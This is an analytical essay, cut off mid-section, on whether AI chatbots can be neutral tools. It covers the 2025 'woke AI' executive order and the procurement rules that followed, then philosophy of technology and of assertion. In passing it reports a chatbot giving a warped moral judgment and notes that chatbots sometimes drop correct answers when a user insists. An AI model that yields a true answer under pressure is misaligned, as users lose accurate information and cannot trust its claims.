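# Can an AI system that makes factual claims be a neutral tool?

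## The claim that AI is a neutral tool

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), that limits which large language models US government agencies may buy. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text and write replies to users. The order requires that the models agencies buy answer factual questions truthfully and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

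Many critics of AI companies share the neutral-tool claim, which holds that an AI system has no values of its own. Values come from the people who use it, or from tuning that its maker should have left out. The tuning they usually mean is safety tuning, which is training that shapes what a chatbot refuses, qualifies or says on sensitive matters. The claim is much less obvious for a system that tells people what caused a war or whether a vaccine is safe than it is for a hammer or a spreadsheet.

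### The order and what agencies did with it

Trump's order contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer requests for factual information or analysis truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle forbids models to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily access them.

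That exception allows a user who asks for a campaign speech to have one, since the user prompted the partisanship. It also covers political judgments that are "readily accessible", and Trump directed his budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. The neutrality principle therefore seems closer to a labelling rule than to a ban, since a developer may apparently build a political judgment into a model, provided the buyer can find out about it.

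The order also defines some of the ideology in advance. Its definition of DEI includes the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, which is a fault by anyone's standard. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and debate. A model that gives a truthful account of the evidence on unconscious bias can hardly avoid using the concept, and the order has no rule for that case.

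The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principles into purchasing rules on December 11, 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures and set up a way for staff to report outputs that break the principles. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on compliance, and an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. At a minimum, vendors provide their acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to submit complaints. Agencies that want more may ask about training, standing instructions, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests that give the model matching prompts on political topics. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encouraged agencies to apply the rules there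 too.

Merve Hickok, a policy researcher at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that enforcement was weak, because agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable" and vendors largely do their own testing. The government also kept expanding its use of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, after Hickok's group and others had warned OMB that it was neither objective nor neutral.

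The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, then struggled to write neutrality into contract language. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from early in the year, copied the principle almost word for word but dropped the exception for judgments that users prompt or can see. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign news reports, the Business Software Alliance objected that a language model, unlike a calculator, produces probable answers and so cannot be perfectly accurate. The alliance, which speaks for Microsoft, OpenAI and others, asked GSA for a standard of commercially reasonable effort instead.

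GSA conceded much of this. Its final clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the clause no longer bans embedding partisan or ideological judgments, and that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model's answers factual and explicit about uncertainty. The clause therefore keeps the demand for truth but drops most of the demand for neutrality, although GSA can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that they reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

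By contrast, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, reminded the armed services on October 20, 2026 that they must comply with the White House directives. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the three templates that came with the reminder. They give buyers standard language for requesting proof of compliance and enforcing both principles. Officials may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

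### Who else makes the claim, and why

The military had taken up the idea months earlier. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that rules out models with "ideological 'tuning' that interferes with their ability to provide objectively truthful responses". The department ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, so that no company's usage policy would limit what the military does with a model. Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech quoted by Gizmodo that models should be "factually accurate, mission relevant, without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications."

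Some of the most prominent voices are people from the technology business who now hold public office. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser, said the order was aimed mainly at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*. Hansen reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk that Sacks also warned that DEI in models could lead to "algorithmic discrimination". Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic trains its models on a document it calls a constitution, and before the Pentagon applied the label, the company had refused it unrestricted use of them. In Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, Michael objected to a company with "a different policy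 preference that is baked into the model". Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security.

There are some serious reasons behind these statements. One is distrust of the people who tune the models. Nobody elected them, and a handful of companies supply most of the chatbots that people use. A preference trained into a model reaches every user at once, usually without any sign that someone made a choice. Chatbot users see one fluent answer and have little to compare it with, whereas newspaper readers know roughly where the editors stand and can buy another paper.

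A second reason is user autonomy. Adults (and governments, within the law) can decide for themselves what to ask and what to do with the answer, and a refusal replaces their judgment with the developer's. GSA's early draft made this a requirement, stating that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of its vendor's discretionary policies.

Tuning has also gone wrong. In February 2024, Google's image generator drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex. The order cites the case without naming Google, lists the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings among the subjects, and attributes the errors to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. This case is the critics' best evidence because anyone can check the pictures against the historical record. The order's two other examples don't involve factual errors. In one, a model would not make images celebrating the achievements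 of white people but did so for other groups, which is unequal treatment and a fair complaint. In the other, a model's output stated that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That is a bad moral judgment, which an appeal to accuracy alone cannot correct.

A person can distrust developers and still doubt the government's remedy. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that defends free speech online, agreed in an interview with Will that bias in models is a significant problem. But McSherry worried that officials could use the phrase "ideological content" against whatever views they dislike. Michael's complaint was about a preference different from the department's own, and Hegseth said in the same speech that the department's AI "will work for us". In its version of the claim, the military conflates a tool that serves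 its owner with one that favours no side.

### How a chatbot is made

Whether tuning spoils something neutral depends partly on what exists before the tuning, so it helps to know the order of work.

To build an AI assistant, a developer first trains a base model on an enormous body of text, such as web pages, books and computer code, after filtering out what the developer considers junk. A program hides the next word (or fragment of a word) from a neural network, has the network predict it, and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word a little more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the network is very good at continuing text, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It continues a conspiracy theory as readily as an encyclopedia entry, because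 its training rewarded likely text, whether or not the text was true.

The developer next trains the model to act as an assistant. People write sample conversations in which an assistant gives helpful replies, and the model learns to imitate those replies. Then human raters, or another AI model following written guidelines, compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the preferred kind more often. This training teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and say when it is unsure.

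Safety tuning applies the same methods to sensitive matters, such as which requests to decline, what to say about elections or race, and how to respond to someone in danger. It changes the same weights as the rest of the training, so there is no separate safety part that an engineer could remove. Developers often run assistant training and safety tuning together, and the distinction between them is partly a matter of naming. Anthropic's constitution covers both. The hosts of a Lawfare podcast described it as more than 20,000 words on the model's values, character and ethics, and as both a training tool and a means of transparency. Anthropic publishes the document, so the judgments in it would seem to fall under the order's exception for what users can readily see, but Michael still objected to them.

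The system prompt comes last. It is a set of standing instructions that the operator (the developer or a business that has built a product on the model) places before the user's message. An airline might tell the model to discuss only flights and to be polite about delays. The system prompt does not change the model's weights, and an operator can rewrite it in minutes. Many products also use filters, which are separate programs that block certain questions or answers.

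OMB lists all of these stages among the things an agency may ask a vendor about. The list includes system prompts that guide a model when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Acknowledging uncertainty is part of the truth-seeking principle, and developers get that behaviour largely through instructions like these and through training after the base model stage. The White House therefore asked for a model tuned towards truthfulness and away from certain political judgments, which is harder to specify than an untuned one.

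### Four claims in one phrase

People who call AI a neutral tool may mean any of four things, and the phrase makes them easy to run together.

- The system has no purposes of its own. It wants nothing, any more than a hammer does.
- Responsibility lies with the user, who decides what to ask and what to do with the result.
- Developers should add no values. This is a rule about how companies ought to behave.
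- Factual output is value-free: when a model reports an unemployment rate or the date of a battle, no moral or political value enters into the answer.

None of these claims follows from the others. A loaded die has no purposes, but it still lands on six more often than a fair one. Someone can want developers to keep their politics out of a product while doubting that any answer is wholly free of values. Trump's own order departs from the claim about responsibility, because if an agency cancels a contract over a model that breaks the order's principles, the vendor pays to remove the model, whatever the user typed.

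Together, though, the four claims make an argument against safety tuning. None of the critics states it in full, but it is roughly as follows.

1. The system has no purposes of its own, so any moral or political value in its answers comes from a person.
2. Values that come from the user are legitimate, because the user chose them and answers for them.
3. Before safety tuning, the system's factual answers contain no such values.
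4. Safety tuning puts the developer's values into those answers.
5. Developers should add no values.
6. Therefore safety tuning corrupts a neutral instrument, and developers should leave it out.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that factual answers are value-free before tuning. If they aren't, tuning doesn't corrupt them but replaces one mixture of values with another, which may be better or worse. The opening premise also counts only the user and the developer who tunes the model, and omits the millions of people who wrote the text it learned from and whoever decided which text to keep. Google's image generator shows that tuning can distort facts, but it doesn't establish either premise. The argument requires the stronger claim that an untuned model would have had no values to distort.

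A simpler difficulty is that the order requires the same product to be both truthful and a tool. People expect truthfulness of witnesses, reporters and friends. A hammer can be well or badly made, but it makes no claims, so nobody can require it to be truthful.

A defender can reply that some tools do give information. A buyer can require a thermometer to be accurate without treating it as a witness, and "truthful" in the order may mean only "accurate". That reply is fair for questions with a settled answer. But a thermometer can be checked against an agreed scale, and it never has to judge which information is reliable. A model asked whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment has to decide which studies count, how much disagreement makes the evidence "contradictory", and what to mention first. Hickok wondered how OMB expects a model to determine the accuracy of an analysis at all.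 Part of Hickok's reasoning, that models only reflect patterns in their training text, is outdated now that models look up sources and produce proofs that a computer can check. Someone still has to choose what the model should be accurate against if "truthful" means accurate, and if the word means what it does for a witness, a model shouldn't have been compared to a hammer.

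## What it means to call a technology neutral

The value-neutrality thesis, which philosophers of technology have debated for decades, is the view that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and only its uses have moral or political value. In an example from Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), one person murders an innocent with a knife and another peels an orange for someone starving, and the knife is the same in both cases. Most philosophers who study technology reject the thesis, but many engineers take it for granted. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who says that the same hammer can be used to build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry, who extends the point to algorithms.

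### The thesis and Pitt's defence of it

Heyndels defines the neutrality thesis as the claim that, necessarily, technological artefacts do not embody moral values. An artefact here is an object that people intentionally make for a purpose. The word "necessarily" makes this a strong claim, because a single possible artefact that embodies a moral value would refute it. In a weaker version, artefacts do embody values, but always opposing ones that cancel out, though Heyndels doubts that anyone could calculate whether they do.

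The strong version, that no artefact can embody a value, is a problem for critics of safety tuning such as Emil Michael at the Pentagon. If it is true, Anthropic can't have built a policy preference into its model, and a tuned model is exactly as neutral as an untuned one. The neutral-tool claim therefore depends on the narrower view that a model can carry values but has none until somebody tunes it.

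Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, published the fullest defence of the strong version in 2014. Miller and Heyndels both reconstruct it in roughly these steps:

1. If an artefact embodied a value, people could identify that value by examining the artefact.
2. Nobody can identify values by examining artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts do not embody values.

To support the second step, Pitt imagines a drawing of a road bridge that a racist official supposedly ordered, and asks the reader to point to the racism. The drawing has numbers for the bridge's height and the roadbed's depth, and nothing on the paper marks either number as a value. The bridge itself is made of bricks, stones and pavement, and if values are there too, Pitt asks, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

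Pitt also asks whose values an object would hold. The president of Virginia Tech may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player may see it as a step towards a professional career. For Pitt, a value is a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. By this definition the stadium can't hold values, because it can't endorse anything.

Miller objects that this definition settles the question in advance. If values are acts of endorsement, objects can't have them, and examining the bridge could not change that. Heyndels thinks the definition is wrong because values such as fairness and loyalty are what people endorse, not the act of endorsing them. Miller compares the stadium to a five-dollar bill, which is still a five-dollar bill even if somebody doubts it. The building also limits how people can plausibly interpret it, since a university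 that didn't care about football would have built only a few bleachers.

Pitt's fallback argument is that even if artefacts contain values, they do so only in the trivial sense that every product of a human decision does, because everyone who builds anything weighs one good against another. Miller replies that artefacts are special because they last. The builders of New York's subway made no provision for wheelchairs, and correcting that now would mean digging up much of the system. This reply is less convincing for software, which an owner can often change overnight, although Miller points out that in 2016 the US nuclear arsenal still depended on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks.

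### What a design is for

Pitt's bridge comes from a much older argument. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986; first published in 1980) describes two ways technical things can be political.

Winner argues that some technologies by their nature require a particular arrangement of power, or at least suit it much better than the alternatives. His clearest case is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any state that owns one, democratic or not, needs a rigid chain of command to control it. Solar power is a milder case, because it suits local control without requiring it. Winner leaves open how many technologies resemble the bomb, since what looks like a technical requirement may be an arrangement that a ruling group imposed for its own purposes.

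Sometimes people could have designed a technology differently, and the design they chose settles a conflict in their community. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for a Chicago factory that made harvesting equipment. The machines produced worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled men who had organized a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

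Winner's most famous example is some two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, supposedly ordered them too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, could not easily get to Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

The well-known story about Moses's low bridges is doubtful. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traced it to two of Caro's interviews, one with Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro and one with a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. American parkways were pleasure roads that excluded buses and trucks anyway, and travellers could take ordinary roads to the beaches. The historian Kenneth Jackson thinks that Caro was wrong and that the bridges were low because of cost. City Journal, which reports Jackson's view, also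 mentions a 1937 timetable with daily buses from Queens to Jones Beach.

But when Thomas Campanella, a planning historian at Cornell, measured the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway, he found that clearances were usually at least a foot lower than on comparable roads, according to Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* puts the eastbound average at 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. Campanella agrees that the ban on buses had nothing to do with race. So the bridges are unusually low, but the evidence for the motive is mainly Shapiro's word. The bridges can't have kept many buses out while the ban lasted, though repealing a ban is easier than raising two hundred bridges.

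Who is right hardly matters to the logic of the debate, since a merely possible racist bridge would refute the strong thesis. Heyndels finds the dispute more useful as an example of historians using interviews, measurements and records to find out what the bridges were for, which is the kind of investigation that Pitt's second step rules out. Pitt looked for values among weights and colours because he treated the bridge only as a physical object. But a physical description of a hammer can't even establish whether it is a good hammer or a broken one. People need to know its function to judge that, and they can discover functions through evidence, as biologists did when they worked out that the heart pumps blood.

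Heyndels argues that if the purpose of a design is open to moral judgment, and people mostly use the object for that purpose, the object embodies the corresponding value. Spikes on a city bench embody hostility to homeless people because the designer wanted to stop them sleeping there and the spikes do stop them. Heyndels also allows for harm that nobody intended. In 2009, users found that a Hewlett-Packard camera followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. The camera was unfair regardless of what its engineers intended.

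The argument is weakest where it moves from function to value. Evidence can show that spikes keep people off a bench, but concluding that this is cruel, or that it is a fair way to keep seats free, requires a moral premise. Pitt could also reply that the historians are looking for Moses's purposes, and that those were in Moses. Heyndels partly agrees, since he traces embodied values back to human intentions or culpable neglect and holds people responsible for them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to say that the value is also in the object.

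Miller offers a stricter test, under which an artefact embodies a value if some of its physical features serve a value-laden function and have no other reasonable justification. Moses's bridges probably fail this test, because cost could explain their height. Miller's example of an artefact that passes, taken from the philosopher Eric Katz, is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. Katz noted that the furnaces had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and that they mixed the ashes of different people. An engineer who studied them could infer their purpose without knowing anything about the architect. Pitt seems to gain little by insisting that the evil was only in the people who ordered them.

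### What a tool makes easier

A technology can also change a society in ways nobody planned. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass. It cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

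Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, turned cases like this into a general argument. Morrow argues against a version of the thesis about consequences, which holds that a new technology has bad effects on balance only if its users have vicious preferences or don't know what they are doing. The philosopher John Danaher set out the reply to this thesis step by step in a 2017 post for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics.

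People weigh the drawbacks of their options against the benefits. Technology reduces the drawbacks of some options, so some people will switch to them even though their preferences stay the same. Morrow's example is a woman who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Seeing a Broadway show takes nine hours, so she goes to the local theatre instead. If a fast train cut the outing to five hours, she might well choose Broadway.

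That switch is harmless, but others aren't. Each fishing crew gains by catching more, but all of them lose if the fish run out. Crews with rods could hardly empty a bay, while crews with industrial trawlers can do it easily. The stock can collapse even though every crew member is a fairly decent person who wanted a good catch, which the thesis rules out.

One could still blame the crews. Morrow answers that wanting a good catch is not wrong in itself, that the harm comes from everyone's choices together, and that inventors can't assume everyone will behave perfectly. Danaher is less sure, because a skipper who understands how fish stocks collapse and overfishes anyway seems to deserve some blame. Both may be right, but however the blame is divided, the prediction is still that crews given trawlers will catch more fish.

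*All Technology is Value-neutral* offers a neater defence, treating technology as a set of routes between states of the world. A tunnel gives drivers a direct way from A to B, and those who take it do so because they want to be at B. The value lies in that desire, not in the tunnel. This is consistent with everything Morrow says, but it doesn't support the conclusion people usually want to draw from neutrality, that makers needn't worry about which routes they open. Danaher adds that the effect can be good as well as bad, since cheap monitoring makes it easier to enforce fishing quotas.

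In *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2023), the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi describes every technology as "double-charged", with one pull towards good uses and another towards evil ones. When the two pulls are close to equal, people think the technology is neutral. Designers influence the strength of each pull, which is why a Swiss Army knife and a bayonet differ morally although both are blades. Floridi opposes the view that governments should regulate how AI is used and leave its design alone. He also considers it irresponsible to release chatbots in order to see what goes wrong, because this shifts the makers' responsibility onto users.

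The metaphor is helpful, but it is unclear how anyone would measure the charges. Floridi believes that in digital technology the good charge is much stronger than the bad one. Checking this would require a common scale for the benefit of a faster diagnosis and the harm of a more convincing scam, and Heyndels's doubt about values that cancel out applies here too. Even without such a scale, a technology whose good and bad charges balance is still different from one that has no charge.

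### Four senses of "neutral"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for four properties. An artefact can be neutral in any of these senses:

- Intrinsic worth: it is neither good nor bad apart from anyone's aims and judgments.
- Design intention: its makers had no moral or political aim in choosing its features.
- Choices: its availability does not make people more likely to choose some morally significant option.
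- Effect: its actual consequences are neither good nor bad on balance, and they do not favour one group over another.

A hammer, a gun and a speed bump give different results.

| Sense | Hammer | Gun | Speed bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic worth | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Design intention | Neutral: the aim is to drive nails | Varies: a military rifle is for wounding and killing, a target pistol for sport | Not neutral: the aim is to protect people from fast cars |
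| Choices | Close to neutral | Not neutral: killing becomes quick and possible from a distance | Not neutral: speeding becomes unpleasant |
| Effect | Mostly good, since people build far more than they smash | Depends on who has guns and under what laws | Usually good, but it also slows ambulances |

All three are neutral in intrinsic worth, but this does little to support Pitt's position, because his opponents accept it. Miller agrees that a gun floating in outer space is neutral, because there is nobody it could threaten. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, who hold that a sea dike embodies the value of safety, also grant that the values in artefacts are relative to human standards.

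The gun is the hardest to classify. "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is true about who decides, but it doesn't address whether having a gun changes the decision. Even the experience of carrying one varies. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. The educator Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would eventually pull the trigger. Settling the matter requires data on what large numbers of people do with and without guns, because inspecting the gun or asking one owner isn't enough.

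The speed bump causes a different problem for the thesis, which attributes all value to use, because drivers don't use a speed bump. A local council installs it, and then every driver has to slow down, whatever their values. A refusal that a developer has trained into a chatbot works in much the same way.

An artefact can be neutral in one sense but not in another. The tomato harvester was neutral in intention but not in effect. If Caro was right about Moses, the low bridges were not neutral in intention, but they had no effect for as long as buses were banned anyway. So when somebody calls an AI system neutral, it helps to ask which sense they mean, because evidence that it is neutral in one sense is often no evidence that it is neutral in the others.

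### The press and the page

None of these objects conveys information. A printing press is closer to AI because it reproduces words. It can print a hymn or a libel, and it works the same way whether the sentences are true or false. It is neutral about what it prints, but not in every sense, since it makes reaching thousands of readers cheap.

A printed page is different because it contains statements. Calling a tax "theft" in a leaflet condemns the tax. If Pitt asked where the value was, one could point to that word.

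Miller and Heyndels disagree about a similar case, a road sign that reads "danger". A defender of neutrality can claim that the sign is just a plate and that the value of safety belongs to the message. Miller replies that every message needs some material to carry it, and that the sign's shape and reflective surface serve safety too. Heyndels thinks Pitt could accept all of this and still hold that the metal is neutral, since it carries a message only because people read it as one. That seems right about the metal, but people who complain about a slanted leaflet object to what it says rather than to the ink. Trump's order also concerns what models tell people, so the question is whether their answers contain values, regardless of where philosophers locate those values.

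A chatbot can be more like the press or more like the page, depending on the task. If a user pastes in a letter and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, it works much like a press, because the user has supplied the content. If the user asks whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, the chatbot supplies the answer, so it is more like the page.

We can separate the machine's contribution from the user's by keeping the user's input fixed and changing the machine. Two presses set with the same type will print the same text, but two chatbots asked the same question may give different answers. If their answers still differ consistently after enough repetitions to average out randomness, the difference can't have come from the user. Critics of safety tuning already accept this reasoning when they complain that a tuned model answers the same question differently from an untuned one.

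A chatbot differs somewhat from a printed page, which is the same for every reader, because it writes new text each time. It can write a leaflet against a tax and then another in favour of it. Someone defending its neutrality could argue that a machine that will write for any side is a kind of press. This is a good argument about leaflets, where the user chooses the side, but a user who only wants to know what is true has not chosen one.

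Pitt's defence is not much help here, even if it is sound for hammers. His second step was that nobody can find values by examining an artefact, but people often find values in text by reading it. Software can also be open to inspection. Heyndels points out that a skilled programmer could tell from the code of X, formerly Twitter, whether it boosts its owner's posts. The weights of a language model are much harder to read than ordinary code, but anyone can ask the model questions and compare the answers.

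Pitt could still say that the values on a page belong to its author, and so to a person. This is plainly true of a leaflet, but it is hard to say who the author of a chatbot's answer is. The user typed only the question, nobody at the company wrote the reply, and the people who wrote the training text were writing about other things. Pitt's defence is weak until someone can identify the people whose values these are, and that depends on whether the chatbot's output is an assertion and who is responsible for it.

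A better reply is that the chatbot may add information without adding values. A thermometer also displays a number that its user didn't write, and two chatbots may disagree only because one found newer figures. Comparing their answers shows that the system contributes content, but not that the content is value-laden. However, this reply no longer relies on the comparison with hammers. It depends on the claim that factual answers can be free of values, and Pitt's search for values in bricks and pavement gives no reason to believe that.

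## Whether a chatbot asserts anything, and who answers for it

An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true in a way that lets other people hold the speaker to account. A museum guard who tells a visitor the wrong closing time has made an assertion and owes the visitor an apology, or at least an explanation, whereas nobody expects either from a stopped clock. A chatbot that gives the wrong closing time resembles the guard in some ways and the clock in others, and philosophers of language disagree about which resemblance matters.

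Their dispute matters to the neutral-tool claim because Joseph Pitt defends the neutrality of artefacts by attributing every value to a person. Anyone who applies that defence to a chatbot's answers has to identify the person making the claims in them.

### What makes a sentence an assertion

To assert something is to claim that it is the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*. Uttering a declarative sentence is not enough, since someone who says "If it is raining, the umbrella sellers will be out" says the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. The logician Gottlob Frege called the missing element assertoric force, which a sentence has in a weather report but not in a novel.

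Many philosophers explain this force through a rule that binds anyone who asserts. They disagree about which rule it is:

- Knowledge norm: assert only what you know.
- Truth norm: assert only what is true.
- Justification norm: assert only what you have good reason to believe.
- Belief norm: assert only what you believe.

Timothy Williamson, who started the current debate in 1996, defends the knowledge norm. It explains why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd, and why it seems wrong to tell people flatly that their lottery ticket lost when all you know is the odds. Critics think the knowledge norm demands too much. Suppose a friend asks whether you have any pets at home and you mention your cat, unaware that thieves have just stolen it. Your answer is false, so the knowledge and truth norms both forbid it, yet it seems the right answer to give. The belief norm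 demands too little, because it lets people assert a hunch.

Jennifer Lackey supports the justification norm with the case of Stella, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism but recognizes that the evidence favours evolution. Stella tells the class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she can't know it, but it is what a teacher ought to say.

Experiments on ordinary speakers first seemed to favour the knowledge norm. In one by John Turri, a collector named Maria wrongly thinks she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one, and most participants answered that she should not tell a guest she has it. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann later found that participants had taken "should" to be about what would serve Maria's aims. When the researchers made clear that they were asking what she was entitled to say, most answers fitted the justification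 norm, as did most answers in separate studies by Markus Kneer. The evidence therefore currently favours the justification norm. It is also the easiest norm to apply to a machine, since people can investigate whether an answer is supported by good evidence without first settling whether the machine believes anything.

Other philosophers define assertion by what the speaker has to do afterwards. Charles Sanders Peirce held that people who assert something risk social or moral penalties if it turns out false, unless they have a good excuse. According to Robert Brandom, speakers must defend their claims against reasonable challenges, and they also entitle listeners to repeat those claims and draw conclusions from them. John MacFarlane adds that speakers can instead pass the challenge on to their source or withdraw the claim. If someone challenges a tour guide who dates a bridge to 1850, the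 guide must produce the records, name the historian they relied on, or withdraw the date.

Some philosophers doubt that assertion is a single practice. Philosophers who think a rule governs assertion often compare it to the rules of chess. But chess players rarely disagree about the rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* points out, while philosophers can't agree on the rule for assertion. Herman Cappelen concludes that assertion is not a distinct kind of act, because the standards people apply to what others say vary too much with the context. If he is right, there may be no deep fact about whether chatbots assert. People would still have to decide what standards a chatbot's answers should meet and who has to deal with complaints.

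### Reasons to think that chatbots assert

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. One is that chatbots seem to function to inform people. Their answers are informative often enough to explain much of their use, and so part of why companies keep them running.

Another reason to think chatbots make assertions is that they also use words in other ways, such as asking questions, issuing warnings, quoting people and playing characters. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean that a model has presented a falsehood as a fact, and they don't worry in the same way about false sentences in a short story that a user asked for. This distinction makes little sense unless some of a chatbot's output has something like the force of an assertion.

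The remaining reason is how chatbots behave after they answer. If a user challenges an answer, a good chatbot will usually defend it, explain its basis, avoid contradicting it in the next sentence, and withdraw it when the user shows it is wrong. This is most of what Brandom and MacFarlane require of a speaker. The reason is weaker when a chatbot gives up a correct answer merely because the user insists, since a speaker who stands behind a claim doesn't do that.

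Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* also draws on Brandom. A model can refer to the right person or place and still produce a false statement about it, so Poibeau treats factual error more as a matter of commitment and accountability than of whether the model's words refer to things in the world.

### Four objections

According to the objection from understanding, speakers must understand what they assert. A system that learned only from text might know which words go with "red" without knowing what red is. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. Blind people have a partial grasp of "red", and concepts such as addition, energy or wrongness depend much less on the senses. Most leading chatbots also now process images and sound, so the objection no longer applies well to them.

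A second objection is that assertion requires attitudes such as belief and intention. If ants happened to trace the words "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in sand, they would not be asserting it, because they would not intend to say anything. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that assertion depends on deciding whether to say what one believes, so a machine that can't make that decision can't assert anything.

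There is some evidence that language models have states a little like beliefs. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. So the models had an internal state that tracked truth and affected their output, which is part of what a belief does. Williams and Bayne claim only that such states are somewhat belief-like, and other researchers urge caution about inferring beliefs from such results.

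The objection from other minds relies on Paul Grice's analysis of communication. On his account, a speaker intends the listener to believe something, to recognize that intention, and to hold the belief partly because of that recognition. This requires thinking about someone else's thoughts. Studies up to 2024 found that models did this unreliably, though models have changed a great deal since. Grice's requirements are the weaker part of the objection, because adults in ordinary conversation seem to rely mostly on cruder shortcuts, and children under three tell people things even though they may be unable to meet the requirements at all.

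The final objection is that the norms of assertion might not apply to a chatbot, even if its sentences match them. Similarly, somebody who pushes chess pieces around at random isn't playing chess badly, because the rules don't apply to what they're doing.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, adds a moral argument. When people tell each other things in good faith, they care about getting them right for the listener. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect and argues that we owe it to anyone who has it for us. Since we don't owe it to language models, Almotahari concludes that they must lack it, and that without it they can't give anyone their word.

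Almotahari also considers the reply that the machine's state of mind doesn't matter. On this view, if an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee reads it out, it is also one when a computer produces it, because passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Almotahari answers that people can learn from a reliable indicator, such as a clock, without anyone having told them anything. That distinction is a good one, but the argument infers what models are capable of from what we owe them, and readers who are unsure what they owe a language model will find the premise no more certain than the conclusion.

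### The thermometer that takes complaints

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) give the most exact version of the objection from norms. On their account, something can assert only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to be true or informative. It can have this function and still be false. A fuel gauge that reads full when the tank is empty has failed at its job, but a painting of the gauge has not, because its job isn't to show how much fuel is in a tank.

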